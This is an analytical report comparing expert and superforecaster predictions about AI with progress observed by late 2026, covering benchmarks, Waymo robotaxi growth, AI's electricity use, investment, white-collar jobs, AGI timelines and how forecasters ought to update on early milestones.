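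Forecasts about what will be feasible are also difficult to disprove. In 2016, researchers gave AI a 90% chance of beating people at the video game Angry Birds within six years. AI hadn't done so by early 2023, probably because no leading laboratory had seriously tried. Other forecasts are ambiguous. In 2019, DeepMind's AlphaStar could beat 99.8% of human players at the strategy game StarCraft II, but it hadn't clearly surpassed the very best. Whether it met the forecast for that game depends on whether "the best human players" means professionals in general or the world champion.

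The predicted dates also depend on how the question is asked. When AI Impacts asked in what year AI would have an even chance of writing a top-forty hit, the median answer was ten years away. When it asked instead for the chance of this happening within ten years, the median answer was 27.5%.

### How the scenarios compare with AI in late 2026

All the matches below are judgements, except for cars, where the answer follows from the definition.

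| Ability | Closest scenario | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Research in mathematics | Rapid in speed, but possibly too expensive to count | Two apparently correct proofs of famous problems |
| Research on AI | Between slow and moderate | Company reports and one small outside test |
| Freelance software jobs | Slow, and partway to moderate | METR's tests and OpenAI's own work |
| Customer service | Probably slow | Weak evidence |
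| Fiction | Slow | Weak evidence |
| Music | Slow or moderate | Weak evidence |
| Cars | Slow | No car meets the definition of full autonomy |
| Household robots | Slow at most | Prototypes and forecasters' opinions |

**Research.** In the slow scenario, AI rarely solves difficult problems, and people make almost every breakthrough. This no longer describes mathematics, where OpenAI's agents took less than four days to solve a problem that had been open for decades. That resembles the rapid scenario, but the rapid scenario is mainly about technology, such as new materials for storing energy and cancer treatments tailored to the patient. Researchers can check a proof with software alone, but these technologies also need laboratory experiments, which take time however quickly AI produces ideas.

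The impressive figures on AI's contribution to AI research come from the AI companies themselves. In September 2026, OpenAI said that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that works under human direction on well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), more than half of the agents' successful tasks of four to eight hours still needed a person to step in. Anthropic reported in the same month that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervise that work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate who was leading.

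Kirgis and colleagues (2026) ran a more independent test in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all of the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. A repeat of one case with GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar outcome. Two cases can't establish a success rate, and researchers may be harsh judges of a rival answer to their own question. Still, the result fits METR's finding that none of the AI evaluations that models designed were useful. AI is much better at carrying out a research plan than at judging which plan is worth pursuing, so in AI research, AI is at most partway to the moderate scenario.

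**Freelance software jobs.** The slow scenario requires AI to handle about half of the jobs that take an experienced person eight hours. The best models have probably reached an 80% success rate on METR's tasks of that length. The moderate scenario requires AI to handle almost all jobs that take up to five days, or about 40 working hours. The best models would probably complete only about half of tasks that long.

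Success rates are lower on real work. In October 2026, OpenAI's agents succeeded on 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks, which is short of the slow scenario. But that work involves a large and unfamiliar body of code, while many freelance jobs are small and separate, more like METR's tasks. Freelance clients, however, often describe what they want badly and change their minds. On balance, AI has probably reached the slow scenario but is still well short of the moderate one.

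**Customer service.** Whether AI meets this description depends largely on what counts as resolving a complaint. A company could count a case as resolved when the customer stops writing, although some customers will have given up. The moderate scenario is even vaguer, because it requires only that a company could replace nearly all of its team and "probably get away with it".

Employment figures provide a little indirect evidence. The number of customer service representatives in the United States fell 4.6% between May 2023 and May 2024, according to government data that FRI showed the panelists. But companies also cut these jobs by moving them abroad, and the scenarios describe what AI can do, not how many people it has replaced. The slow description, in which AI works alongside a human team, seems the safer match.

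**Fiction and music.** The music descriptions at least suggest a test, in which people judge songs without knowing who made them. Chart success would be a poor substitute for that test because it also depends on marketing and on whether listeners want to support a human performer. Existing services can produce a complete song with vocals from a short written request, so the slow description is plausible. The moderate description requires songs of "exceptional emotional depth", and listeners are unlikely to agree on which songs have it.

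In the moderate scenario, AI can write novels good enough for a mainstream publisher. The absence of AI novels from publishers' lists wouldn't prove that AI falls short, because a publisher might refuse a good manuscript on principle and an author might hide how much AI wrote. But a 100,000-word novel needs a consistent plot and style, and no program can check whether it is good. AI has improved more slowly at tasks like this, which is a reason to choose "slow" until a mainstream publisher accepts an AI novel or a blind test shows that AI can meet the standard.

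**Cars.** Engineers call a car Level 5 if it can drive itself wherever, whenever and in whatever weather a typical skilled driver could. It may still stop in conditions too bad for a human driver, such as a white-out snowstorm. The driverless taxis now carrying passengers in US cities are Level 4, which means they need no driver but work only under limited conditions.

Cars therefore match the slow scenario, but they would also have matched it in 2025, because the scenario requires only that no car reach Level 5. They would still match it if driverless taxis spread to every large American city, so the item is a poor measure of progress. The share of trips taken in driverless taxis, which LEAP also asked about, is a better one.

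**Household robots.** Even the slow scenario includes robots that can make coffee and load and unload a dishwasher in some homes. In July 2026, Metaculus users gave a 74% chance that a commercially available, general-purpose robot capable of learning new tasks by video would cost less than $20,000 before 2030. Their reasons included a promising prototype of the Neo robot from the company 1X and the fact that many robots, including humanoid ones, already cost less than $20,000.

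A cheap robot that can learn from videos may still be bad at housework. In Metaculus' *Laborers and Movers*, a page of employment forecasts, the Pro Forecaster Ľuboš Saloky calls humanoid robots experimental rather than ready for production. He cites their high energy use, slow movement, cost, and immature perception and dexterity. A robot that loads a dishwasher in a demonstration might satisfy a generous reading of the slow scenario, which allows robots to be slow and occasionally need help. It wouldn't satisfy a reading that applies FRI's general rule that AI should be about as reliable as a professional.

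### How a divided panel might vote

FRI told panelists that progress might be slow in some areas and fast in others, and asked them to choose the scenario that fits best overall. It didn't say how to weigh the areas. If the panel voted on AI as it stands in late 2026, someone who counted the rows of the table would choose "slow", while someone who cared most about scientific discovery could defend "moderate". The result could therefore depend on the planned mix of voters, which is 40% from computer science, 35% from policy, 15% from industry and 10% from economics.

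In 2025, one LEAP panelist predicted rapid progress in most areas but only moderate progress in robotics, and thought that AI's uneven abilities would keep supplying evidence for "conflicting viewpoints". If abilities are still this uneven in 2030, the votes will probably be split among the scenarios. The average expert's forecast of 28% slow, 49% moderate and 23% rapid could then match the votes quite accurately, even if nearly every panelist agrees about what AI can do.

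## Use at work, robotaxis, electricity and investment

FRI's scenarios describe what AI can do, even if nobody uses it. LEAP also asked how far AI would spread through the economy, and those 2030 forecasts don't seem to be coming true as early as the benchmark forecasts. The clearest case is driverless taxis, which the median expert expected to provide 20% of US ride-hailing trips in 2030. In November 2026 they still provided less than 1%.

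The table combines expert medians from Murphy and colleagues with a data centre forecast that FRI collected in December 2025. The last column shows the steady yearly growth that would take each measure from its starting value to its forecast.

| Measure | Starting value | Median forecast for 2030 | Growth needed per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| US work hours assisted by generative AI | 4.1% (November 2024, revised) | 18% | 27% |
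| US ride-hailing trips in driverless cars | 0.27% (April 2025) | 20% | 114% |
| US electricity used for AI | 1% (2024) | 7% | 38% |
| Global private investment in AI | $130 billion (2024) | $260 billion | 12% |
| Global capacity of hyperscale data centres | 36 GW (2024) | 92 GW | 17% |
| US adults who use AI for companionship daily | 6% (July 2025) | 15% | 18% |
| US white-collar jobs | January 2025 level | 2% higher | 0.3% |

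The starting values are one to two years old, so the table shows how large a change each forecast predicted, but not how much of that change has happened since.

### Robotaxis, worked through

The starting share of 0.27% comes from dividing two numbers. Waymo, a company owned by Alphabet, was providing about 36,000 paid driverless rides a day in April 2025, and Americans took an estimated 13.6 million ride-hailing trips a day in 2024. (FRI labels the result as the share for the last quarter of 2024, when Waymo was smaller.)

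Waymo had grown very quickly up to then and continued to for another year. Its weekly rides rose from 50,000 in May 2024 to 500,000 in March 2026, according to Oh's *Waymo’s now serving more than 500,000 paid robotaxi rides every week*. The last doubling took less than a year, according to InsideEVs' *Waymo Has Doubled Its Weekly Ridership In Under A Year*. The company has been vague about its ridership since then. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, points out that Alphabet gave no weekly figure on its July and October earnings calls, and that a Waymo spokesperson was still saying "over half a million trips each week" on 17 November. Half a million rides a week is about 71,000 a day, or 0.53% of 13.6 million.

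The true share is probably somewhat higher. Waymo has to report its California rides to the state regulator, and *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) gives a September total of 1,528,823, or about 51,000 a day. *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026) cites Bloomberg's estimate that Waymo had more than 2,100 cars in San Francisco and Los Angeles, which works out to about 24 rides per car per day. Sacra, which collects data on private companies, puts the national fleet at about 4,000 cars in early November. If the cars in other states were as busy as those in California, Waymo would be giving about 97,000 rides a day, or 0.71% of the total. They are probably less busy, because many of them are in cities where the service is new.

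Herger asks in a headline whether Waymo gives four million rides a month. With 4,000 cars, that would require about 33 rides per car per day, over a third more than the rate in California, so the figure looks too high. Even if it were right, the share would be just under 1%.

Growth like this compounds, so doublings are a sensible measure of progress. Going from a share of 0.27% to 20% takes 6.2 doublings. By November 2026 Waymo had completed between 1.0 and 1.4 of them, while a steady path to the forecast required 1.7. Waymo is behind but could still reach 20% by the end of 2030 if rides multiply by 2.3 to 2.4 every year. The table shows where other growth rates would lead, starting from a share of 0.53% to 0.71%.

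| Rides multiply each year by | Comparable period | Share at the end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | California, year to September 2026 | 3–4% |
| 2 | Slightly slower than the US from April 2025 to March 2026 | 9–12% |
| 3.5 | US, May 2024 to March 2026 | Passes 20% during 2029 |

These figures leave out Waymo's rivals, whose driverless trips would raise the share. They also hold the total number of ride-hailing trips constant. If robotaxis become cheap enough that people use them instead of their own cars, that total will grow, and reaching 20% of it will take more driverless trips.

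The forecast for 2027 looks much less likely to come true. The median expert expected 7%, which would require rides to grow at least tenfold in little more than a year. Superforecasters expected only 2% in 2027 and 8% in 2030, and the public expected 5% and 12%. Superforecasters did worse than experts on the XPT's AI benchmarks because they expected too little progress, but their caution about robotaxis looks right so far. Still, the typical expert saw a one in four chance that the 2030 share would be 8% or less.

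Reaching 20% at 24 rides per car per day would take about 113,000 cars, 28 times Waymo's present fleet. One LEAP panelist got to 18% by assuming that Waymo would have 3,500 cars in 2026 and that the fleet would keep growing 2.3-fold a year. Waymo has beaten the first number. (The panelist then adjusted the forecast for the possibility that Tesla would put out five times as many cars.)

But rides in California haven't kept up with miles driven. Hubbard reports that Waymo's cars drove 18% more miles there in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, while rides fell by 3%. The cars drove 47.9% of those miles without a passenger, up from 41.1%. This may be partly because Waymo stopped using freeways for more than two months and went back to them gradually from the end of July. Rides recovered strongly in September, but only to 8% above April's weekly peak. Hubbard also suggests that the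 fleet may have grown faster than demand. If so, adding cars at the panelist's rate won't be enough.

Waymo gave fewer rides in the same quarter, but its collision rate in California fell to 6.0 per million miles, the lowest of the seven quarters for which the regulator has published comparable data.

### Generative AI at work

The median expert expected generative AI to assist 4% of US work hours in 2025, 8% in 2027 and 18% in 2030. The panelists saw a starting value of 2%, about half the revised figure of 4.1%, so AI use had probably reached their 2025 forecast before they made it. This is not evidence that AI spread faster than expected, because the panelists had the wrong starting point.

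We can correct for this in the same way as for FrontierMath. Going from 2% to 18% is a rise of 2.38 in log-odds, and the same rise from 4.1% leads to a little over 31%. A result of 18% before 2030 would therefore match the forecast as written but fall well short of the growth the experts expected. The correction is uncertain because 4.1% is only the midpoint of a wide range.

The share of US firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to more recent figures from the Census Bureau's survey of businesses. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok discussed these figures in August 2026. The 22% isn't directly comparable to the panel's 18%, which is a share of work hours. A firm counts as a user even if only one employee uses AI once a week, so the share of firms can be far higher than the share of hours.

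The growth rate is more useful. The share of firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, or about 35% a year. To reach the forecast of 18%, the share of work hours that involve AI needs to grow 27% a year from the revised starting value, or 42% from the value the panelists saw. If hours are growing about as fast as the number of firms, the written forecast is on course and might come true a year or so early. Hours could also grow faster, since people at firms that already use AI may come to use it for more of the day.

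A panelist raised a problem with the measure. If AI lets a lawyer finish a five-hour brief in 30 minutes, it is unclear whether AI has assisted with five hours of work or half an hour. If AI takes over an accountant's reports completely, there are no human hours left for it to assist. The share could therefore level off or fall because AI had become more useful. FRI will settle the forecasting question with a later edition of the same survey, or a similar one, and such surveys rely on workers' own reports of how they spent their time.

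### Electricity and data centres

No official body reported how much US electricity AI used when FRI wrote the electricity question, so FRI's figure of 1% for 2024 is an estimate. The median expert expected AI's share to be 4% in 2027, 7% in 2030 and 12% in 2040. Superforecasters expected 3%, 6% and 10%.

The question covers only servers specialised for AI, so 7% is a higher forecast than it looks. Murphy and colleagues note that it is one and a half times what all US data centres use today. They had also shown panelists a National Academy of Sciences report that projects 4.6% to 9.1% for all data centres in 2030, including those that store email and stream films. The experts' figure for AI alone is in the middle of that range. Either they expected much more growth than the Academy did, or some of them were forecasting for all data centres. Their figure fits more easily with other projections,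 which are higher. One US government report projects that data centres will take 6.7% to 12% as early as 2028, and Epoch AI had suggested about 10% for AI by 2030.

Hyperscale data centres have at least 100 megawatts of capacity each, enough to power about 100,000 households. The International Energy Agency counted 36 gigawatts (GW) of hyperscale capacity worldwide in 2024 and projects 62 to 108 GW by the end of 2030. The median forecasts of experts (92 GW), superforecasters (86 GW) and the public (83 GW) all fall within that range, so panelists seem to have mostly trusted the agency's projection.

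The two forecasts are reasonably consistent. The United States uses roughly 4,000 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, so 7% of that is equivalent to about 32 GW of continuous use, and 1% to less than 5 GW. The increase of about 27 GW is about half of the 56 GW of hyperscale capacity that the panel expected the whole world to add. That share is plausible if the United States keeps building a large part of the world's new capacity.

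Panelists disagreed most about efficiency. Some expected better chips and smaller models to hold electricity consumption down. Others replied that companies would use the savings to run more AI, as happened with training costs after 2022. A few noted that the forecast is for AI's share of total consumption, so if electric cars push up the total, AI could use far more electricity without its percentage rising much. The percentage would also stay low if developers built their data centres abroad.

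### Private investment

The investment forecast is the one most likely to be reached early, because it requires slower growth than in recent years. The median expert expected private investment in AI to be $200 billion in 2027. Investment rose 40%, from $93 billion in 2023 to $130 billion in 2024, and two more years of growth at that rate would bring it to about $255 billion in 2026. Panelists with high forecasts cited average growth of over 30% a year since 2013. At 30%, investment would pass $260 billion in 2027.

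One panelist calculated that even linear growth would bring investment to $355 billion in 2030, and exponential growth would bring it to $997 billion. The median forecast of $260 billion therefore implied a sharp slowdown. Panelists who expected a slowdown usually thought that AI was a bubble, or that the biggest startups would merge or turn to other sources of money. The forecast covers only the calendar year 2030, so if AI is a bubble, investment could pass $260 billion before then, collapse, and still end up close to the median.

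The investment series, from Our World in Data, covers only AI startups that have raised more than $1.5 million. It excludes government money and what listed companies spend on their own research and data centres, so capital spending by Alphabet or Microsoft can't show that the forecast has come true. Sacra reports that Waymo closed a $16 billion funding round, equal to about an eighth of all the private investment in the series for 2024. Whether that round counts depends on how the compilers treat a company that Alphabet controls.

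Investment also differs from use. Investors put money into AI because they expect people to use it later, and they could be wrong even if they invest a lot.

### White-collar jobs

FRI uses six occupations to represent white-collar work: financial managers, human resources specialists, architects, lawyers, public relations specialists and software developers. The median expert expected the number of jobs in these occupations to be 2% higher at the end of 2030 than in January 2025. Murphy and colleagues put the earlier trend at 6.8% growth over the same period. A quarter of the experts expected growth of more than 5%, and another quarter expected a loss of more than 4%.

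Reaching the 2% level early would be evidence against this forecast, because the forecast is for weak growth. The six occupations grew by 1.6% in the year to May 2024, and at that rate they would have passed 2% in the spring of 2026 even if AI had no effect.

The group's total depends heavily on programmers, who hold 37% of its jobs. Their number had already fallen slightly in the year to May 2024, while the other five occupations together grew by 2.6%. If those five kept growing at that rate until the end of 2030 and about a quarter of programming jobs disappeared, the total would rise by only 2%. A milder slowdown across all six occupations would give the same result. One year of data is weak evidence for either scenario.

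Other forecasters are more pessimistic about overall employment. The median forecasts on Metaculus' *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* are 1% growth in US employment by 2027, a 0.5% fall by 2030 and a 4% fall by 2035. The LEAP panel generally didn't expect significant losses in blue-collar or service jobs by 2030.

FRI also asked about the hiring of beginners at the top 15 technology companies. People with a year's experience or less made up 15% of new hires there in 2019 and 2023, but 7% when panelists answered in late 2025. The median expert expected the share to stay near that level until 2040, while superforecasters expected it to recover to 10%. Some panelists attributed the drop to AI and others to the wider economy, and the figures don't show how much each contributed.

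### Why use lags behind ability

LEAP panelists named many obstacles to adoption, and in December 2030 FRI will ask the panel which of them mattered. Unreliability is an obvious one. A programmer who checks an assistant's work can tolerate it failing one time in five, but a company that wants to do without the programmer can't. Even Waymo, whose cars have no driver, keeps staff who help them remotely. Hubbard counts 161,824 cases of remote help in California in the third quarter, about four for every 100 rides. If robotaxis provided 20% of US trips and needed help equally often, staff would have to handle about 109,000 cases a day.

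Organisations also take time to change. Panelists who expected fast adoption at work argued that AI now comes built into the office software people already have. Sceptics answered that a firm must redesign its procedures before it gains much, and that the employees responsible for this may fear that AI will replace them.

In programming, where AI is strongest, research has found larger gains in coding activity than in finished software. He and colleagues (July 2026) put the increase in pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program's code, at 2.09 times. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) reports that Demirer, Musolff and Yang found AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but releases of finished software by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads.

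Simple arithmetic can account for a gap of this size. Suppose that writing code takes up a share f of the work behind a release, and that AI makes that part 2.8 times as fast and leaves the rest alone. Output then rises by a factor of

1 / (1 − f + f / 2.8).

This equals 1.3 when f is about 36%. So if programmers spend just over a third of their effort writing code and the rest deciding what to build, reviewing and testing, releases would rise by about 30%. Even if AI made coding instant, releases would rise by only 56%. The 180% is the top of a range, so the real share of effort spent writing code may be different, and some of the extra code may never have been meant for release. The downloads are harder to dismiss, since they suggest that users didn't want much of the additional software.

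Regulation can impose a delay that better AI doesn't remove. The median expert in LEAP predicted that drugs discovered with AI methods that didn't exist before 2023 would account for 1.6% of sales of newly approved US drugs in 2027, 5% in 2030 and 25% in 2040. Between 2011 and 2020, a successful drug took an average of 10.5 years to get from its first trial in humans to approval. At that speed, a drug that AI discovered in 2023 and that went straight into trials would reach the market in 2033. The 2030 forecast might therefore turn out too high even if AI is superb at finding drugs by 2027.

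## What early arrival would mean for longer forecasts and for policy

AI has already reached several of the scores that LEAP experts forecast for 2030, but in spring 2026 the median LEAP expert didn't expect artificial general intelligence (AGI) until 2050, and the median superforecaster didn't expect it until 2047. Other long-range forecasters also seem slow to update. AI Impacts' date for high-level machine intelligence moved only five years earlier between its last two surveys, and Metaculus users moved their date for general AI later.

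Much of the conflict comes from when people answered and exactly what they were asked.

### The dates and when people gave them

| Milestone | Forecasters | When they answered | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-level machine intelligence | AI researchers | 2016 | 2061 |
| | | 2022 | 2059 |
| | | 2023 | 2047 |
| | | December 2024 | 2042 |
| General AI, as Metaculus defines it | Metaculus users | Early 2025 | 2031 |
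| | | February 2026 | 2033 |
| AGI, as LEAP defines it | LEAP experts | April–May 2026 | 2050 |
| | LEAP superforecasters | April–May 2026 | 2047 |

All of these answers predate the most striking results. LEAP's survey closed a month before Claude Fable 5's score on FrontierMath and four months before OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* came out in September 2026, but the researchers answered in December 2024, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article. That was before AI reached gold level at the Mathematical Olympiad, so the move from 2047 to 2042 can't be a reaction to the milestones of 2025 and 2026.

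Researchers also cut their estimate of the remaining time by a quarter in little more than a year, from 24 years in 2023 to 18 in 2024. The true average date may be earlier still. Portfolio reports that only 10% of the people AI Impacts invited replied, and that employees of the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented because those companies now publish less.

The Metaculus date is from 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, which notes that it moved two years later in one year, after falling from about 50 years away in 2020. Part of that two-year shift is due to the passage of time. If a forecaster always sees a 10% chance that general AI will arrive in the next 12 months, their median is always about six and a half years away, so it moves one year later for every year in which general AI doesn't arrive. The Metaculus median was about six years away in early 2025 and seven in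 February 2026, so only one year of the shift came from users becoming more pessimistic.

Some of these dates may instead reflect what Sarma and colleagues call a "moving horizon" pattern, in which forecasters tend to put AGI 15 to 25 years away whenever they are asked. The last two AI Impacts dates and both LEAP dates were 18 to 24 years away when people gave them. The evidence for the pattern is thin, and the dates from 2016 and 2022 (45 and 37 years away) don't fit it, but the pattern is still a reason not to read much into the exact year.

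### How much the definitions explain

FRI asked LEAP panelists how likely it is that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and when this will happen if it does. To count as AGI, a system must be on the market and, in every mainly non-physical occupation, beat a 90th-percentile professional of 2025 on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. It must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human work.

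The date is for AI mastering every occupation, so it depends on the one AI masters last. Progress in mathematics brings the date forward only if mathematics was what was delaying it. A model that proves famous theorems but can't run a negotiation or design a useful experiment doesn't qualify. A panelist could therefore have predicted all of 2026's benchmark scores correctly and still have given 2050 as the date.

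The median date of 2050 is also conditional on the panel agreeing before 2100, which the median expert gave an 80% chance. Combining the two medians gives a 0.8 × 50%, or 40%, chance of agreement by 2050. The experts' 75th percentile was 2065, and a straight line between 2050 and that date puts even odds of agreement at around 2057.

But different definitions can't fully explain the gap between the two surveys. High-level machine intelligence includes physical work and requires machines to be cheaper than people, so it should arrive after LEAP's AGI, yet AI Impacts' respondents put it eight years earlier. The surveys asked different people, and LEAP's panel includes economists and policy specialists as well as AI researchers. LEAP's wording also adds a delay, since a majority has to notice and accept that AGI exists.

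The researchers' answers are also sometimes inconsistent. A machine that can do every task can do an AI researcher's job, so AI should be able to do that job no later than it can do every task. But according to 80,000 Hours, the median respondent in the 2023 survey gave a 10% chance that AI could do an AI researcher's job by 2043 and a 50% chance that it could do every task by 2047. In the latest round, researchers expected all occupations to be automated in 2098, 56 years after they expected machines to be able to do all tasks. Turning the answers into one date also takes judgement. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability, and an analyst has to fit a curve to each set and then choose how to combine the curves.

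Looser definitions give much earlier dates. In October 2026, the news site Cybernews asked 103 AI researchers about a system that handles a broad range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 22% said that it already exists and another 44% expected it within five years. Yet 52% said that it needs a fundamental breakthrough, so at least 18% must have given that answer while also saying that the system exists or will within five years. If their answers were consistent, they think the breakthrough has recently happened or is only a few years off. But this was a small online poll, and some respondents may well not have compared their answers.

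### The panel's revised view of AI's impact

FRI has asked LEAP panelists for one long-range forecast twice. It uses the Technological Richter Scale, which the statistician Nate Silver devised to rank technologies by their effect on society. Credit cards are at level 7 (technology of the decade), electricity at level 8 (the century), agriculture at level 9 (the millennium), and the rise of humans at level 10 (the epoch). Each level is far rarer than the one below. Panelists divide 100% among the levels according to how likely they think AI is to be at each one in 2040, and FRI calculates each person's average level.

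| Group | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

A rise of 0.20 would result if experts moved 20 percentage points of probability up one level. The superforecasters moved about twice as far, which brought them roughly to where the experts had been nine months earlier. These figures cover only people who answered both times, so a change in the panel's membership can't have caused the shift.

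Individual forecasts changed more than the averages show, and in both directions. The Forecasting Research Institute found that 15% of the experts and superforecasters raised their forecast by more than one level, while 11% lowered it by more than one level. The share of experts who considered "technology of the century" the most likely outcome rose from 38% to 53%.

Forecasters responded modestly to the first months of early results. That seems reasonable for a question about society, because AI's effect in 2040 depends on how widely people use it as well as on what it can do. Driverless taxis and other uses haven't run ahead of their forecasts as test scores have.

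### How much an early milestone should change a forecast

Bayes' rule can show whether a modest response is reasonable. In this example, which uses invented numbers, a forecaster considers three rates of AI progress and estimates how likely each is to produce a certain milestone years ahead of schedule.

| Rate of progress | Belief before | Chance of an early milestone | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|
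| Fast | 25% | 60% | 57% |
| Middle | 50% | 20% | 38% |
| Slow | 25% | 5% | 5% |

Before the result is known, the overall chance of an early milestone is 0.25 × 60% + 0.50 × 20% + 0.25 × 5%, or 26.25%. Fast progress accounts for 15 of those 26.25 percentage points, so if the milestone arrives early, the forecaster should raise the probability of fast progress from 25% to 15 / 26.25, or about 57%.

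A second early milestone would raise belief in fast progress from 57% to 81% if, at each rate of progress, it were independent of the first and had the same chance of arriving early. But FrontierMath and ARC-AGI-2 are not independent in this way, because the same training methods raise both scores, and so does letting models compute for longer. Once one score has jumped, the other is likely to jump whatever the general rate of progress. If the chances of a second early result, given the first, are 90%, 75% and 60% at the three rates of progress, belief in fast progress rises only to 62%. Ten early benchmarks of the same type might therefore give little more evidence of fast progress than two.

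The first update can also be too large. Developers work hard on tests that a program can mark, so AI might pass such tests early even if overall progress were slow. If the chances in the table were 60%, 50% and 40%, one early result would raise belief in fast progress from 25% to only 30%, because the result would then be less surprising in a slow world.

Forecasters must also learn from milestones that don't arrive early. Given the chances in the table, one such milestone should lower their belief in fast progress from 25% to about 14%. Someone who raises their estimate whenever AI beats a benchmark early, but ignores that robotaxis didn't arrive early, will end up believing in fast progress regardless of what happens.

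A forecaster who firmly believes that progress is fast can still be unsure when AGI will arrive. Suppose the forecaster gives AGI by 2040 an 80% chance if progress is fast, 35% if it is middling and 5% if it is slow. The early milestone then raises the overall chance from 39% to 59%. But a forecaster who thinks benchmark progress has little to do with AGI might give 45%, 35% and 25%, and the same milestone would then raise the chance only from 35% to 40%. Most of the argument over the early results is about how closely benchmark progress is tied to AGI.

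### Four readings of the early results

The AI Futures Project and the leaders of several AI companies think general AI will come sooner than forecasters expect. Forecasters underestimated progress on MATH, MMLU, the Olympiad and FrontierMath, and on this view it would be odd if the same people were accurate about AGI. The skills that arrived early, programming and mathematics, are also the ones that AI companies need to build better AI. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, describes a loop in which models that are good at coding and research produce the next generation of models. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September 2026 that internal results had made him more confident that the present pace could lead to AI that improves itself, according to Financial Express's *‘AI could kill all humans’*.

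These people can see unreleased models, but they also have money and reputations at stake. Their forecasts haven't always moved earlier. Sarma and colleagues note that Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027*, moved his estimate from about 2027 to about 2030 in late 2025.

**The early results are in narrow, testable skills.** Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has long doubted that deep learning, the method behind today's AI, can lead to general intelligence. The record of early and late milestones gives his view considerable support. FrontierMath has an answer key, ARC-AGI-2 has a correct grid, and software can check a Lean proof line by line. AI has done worse where no program can check the work, as in METR's tests of judgement. If developers can train AI to do anything a machine can mark, we can infer little from early scores on such tests about how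 well AI would do the rest of a lawyer's or manager's job.

The boundary keeps moving, which weakens this argument. Nobody had solved the Navier–Stokes problem before, so a model can't have memorised the answer. A skill that covers open problems in several branches of mathematics is also not very narrow. Companies may also find ways to mark work that seems impossible to mark today.

**Progress is fast but doesn't compound.** Ramez Naam accepts that AI is improving quickly, but sees no sign that it is speeding up its own progress. AI now does far more of the work at AI companies than it did a year ago. If this were accelerating progress, general measures of ability should be rising faster than before, but Epoch's index has kept rising by roughly 15 points a year. This could be because, as Sarma and colleagues suggest, companies need more and more automation just to maintain the current pace,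 since each improvement is harder to find than the last.

The reply is that AI began making a large contribution only months ago. A company needs time to turn better research into a better model, so any acceleration caused by the AI of 2026 might not be visible until 2027.

**Growth will slow as training runs get more expensive.** The philosopher Toby Ord expects "appreciable slowing in 2027+", according to an Effective Altruism Forum thread on his series about AI and compute. Sarma and colleagues report that the computation used to train leading models has grown four- to sixfold a year since 2010, and that the largest training runs cost between $100 million and $1 billion. Four more years of fourfold growth would multiply the computation by 256. Even if the price of computing fell by 30% a year, the cost of a $1 billion run would rise to $61 billion. Steady progress has so far depended on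 multiplying the computation, and nobody can keep increasing spending that fast for long.

Better algorithms could make up for some of the difference. XPT participants also underestimated what companies would pay, which is some reason to doubt a forecast that money will run out. But there is still a limit somewhere, and someone who accepts that can believe both that AI reached the 2030 scores early and that AGI is decades away.

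### The evidence that would separate them

The doubling time of METR's time horizon can help test three of the four readings. It should keep getting shorter if AI research compounds, stay at roughly three or four months if Naam is right, and get longer after 2027 if Ord is. Naam's and Ord's readings predict nearly the same results through 2026, so we can't tell from the evidence so far which of the two is right.

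Marcus's view is compatible with any doubling time on METR's tests, so testing it requires looking at work that a program can't grade. The evidence from such work is mixed. OpenAI's agents became much more successful at the company's own research tasks during 2026, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI is only getting better at tests. But the models that Epoch AI tried on its own work all fell short of what it expects from employees. Sarma and colleagues would look at performance on unfamiliar problems, questions about cause and effect, and long tasks with many steps, once training runs cost $10 billion or more.

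Measuring whether AI speeds up research is harder, since AI companies hold most of the data and opinions are a poor substitute for it. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced programmers believed that AI had made them 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. Tools have improved a lot since then, so the slowdown is out of date, but people at AI companies may still misjudge how much AI helps them.

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. The researchers largely agreed that AI would go from being an assistant to developing AI by itself, but disagreed about what would happen after that. Those at universities were more sceptical of explosive growth than those at the leading companies. Even so, 20 of the 25 named automating AI research as one of the most severe and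 urgent risks from AI.

### Plans that assume a timetable

Governments have to make AI policy before this argument is settled, a problem that Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) call an "evidence dilemma" in the *International AI Safety Report*. A government that acts too early may get stuck with rules that don't work, while one that waits for conclusive evidence may leave people unprotected. Bengio and colleagues consider it plausible that progress up to 2030 will slow or plateau, continue at its recent rate, or accelerate dramatically.

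Early arrival doesn't rule out any of the three, but even the slowest, a plateau, would no longer be a reason to postpone preparations. If AI stopped improving tomorrow, governments would still have to deal with models whose 2026 scores match what experts expected for 2030.

It also shows how quickly a reference document goes out of date. Bengio and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. By May, METR had measured an 80% time horizon of about three hours. The previous edition of their report had needed two updates within a year for the same reason.

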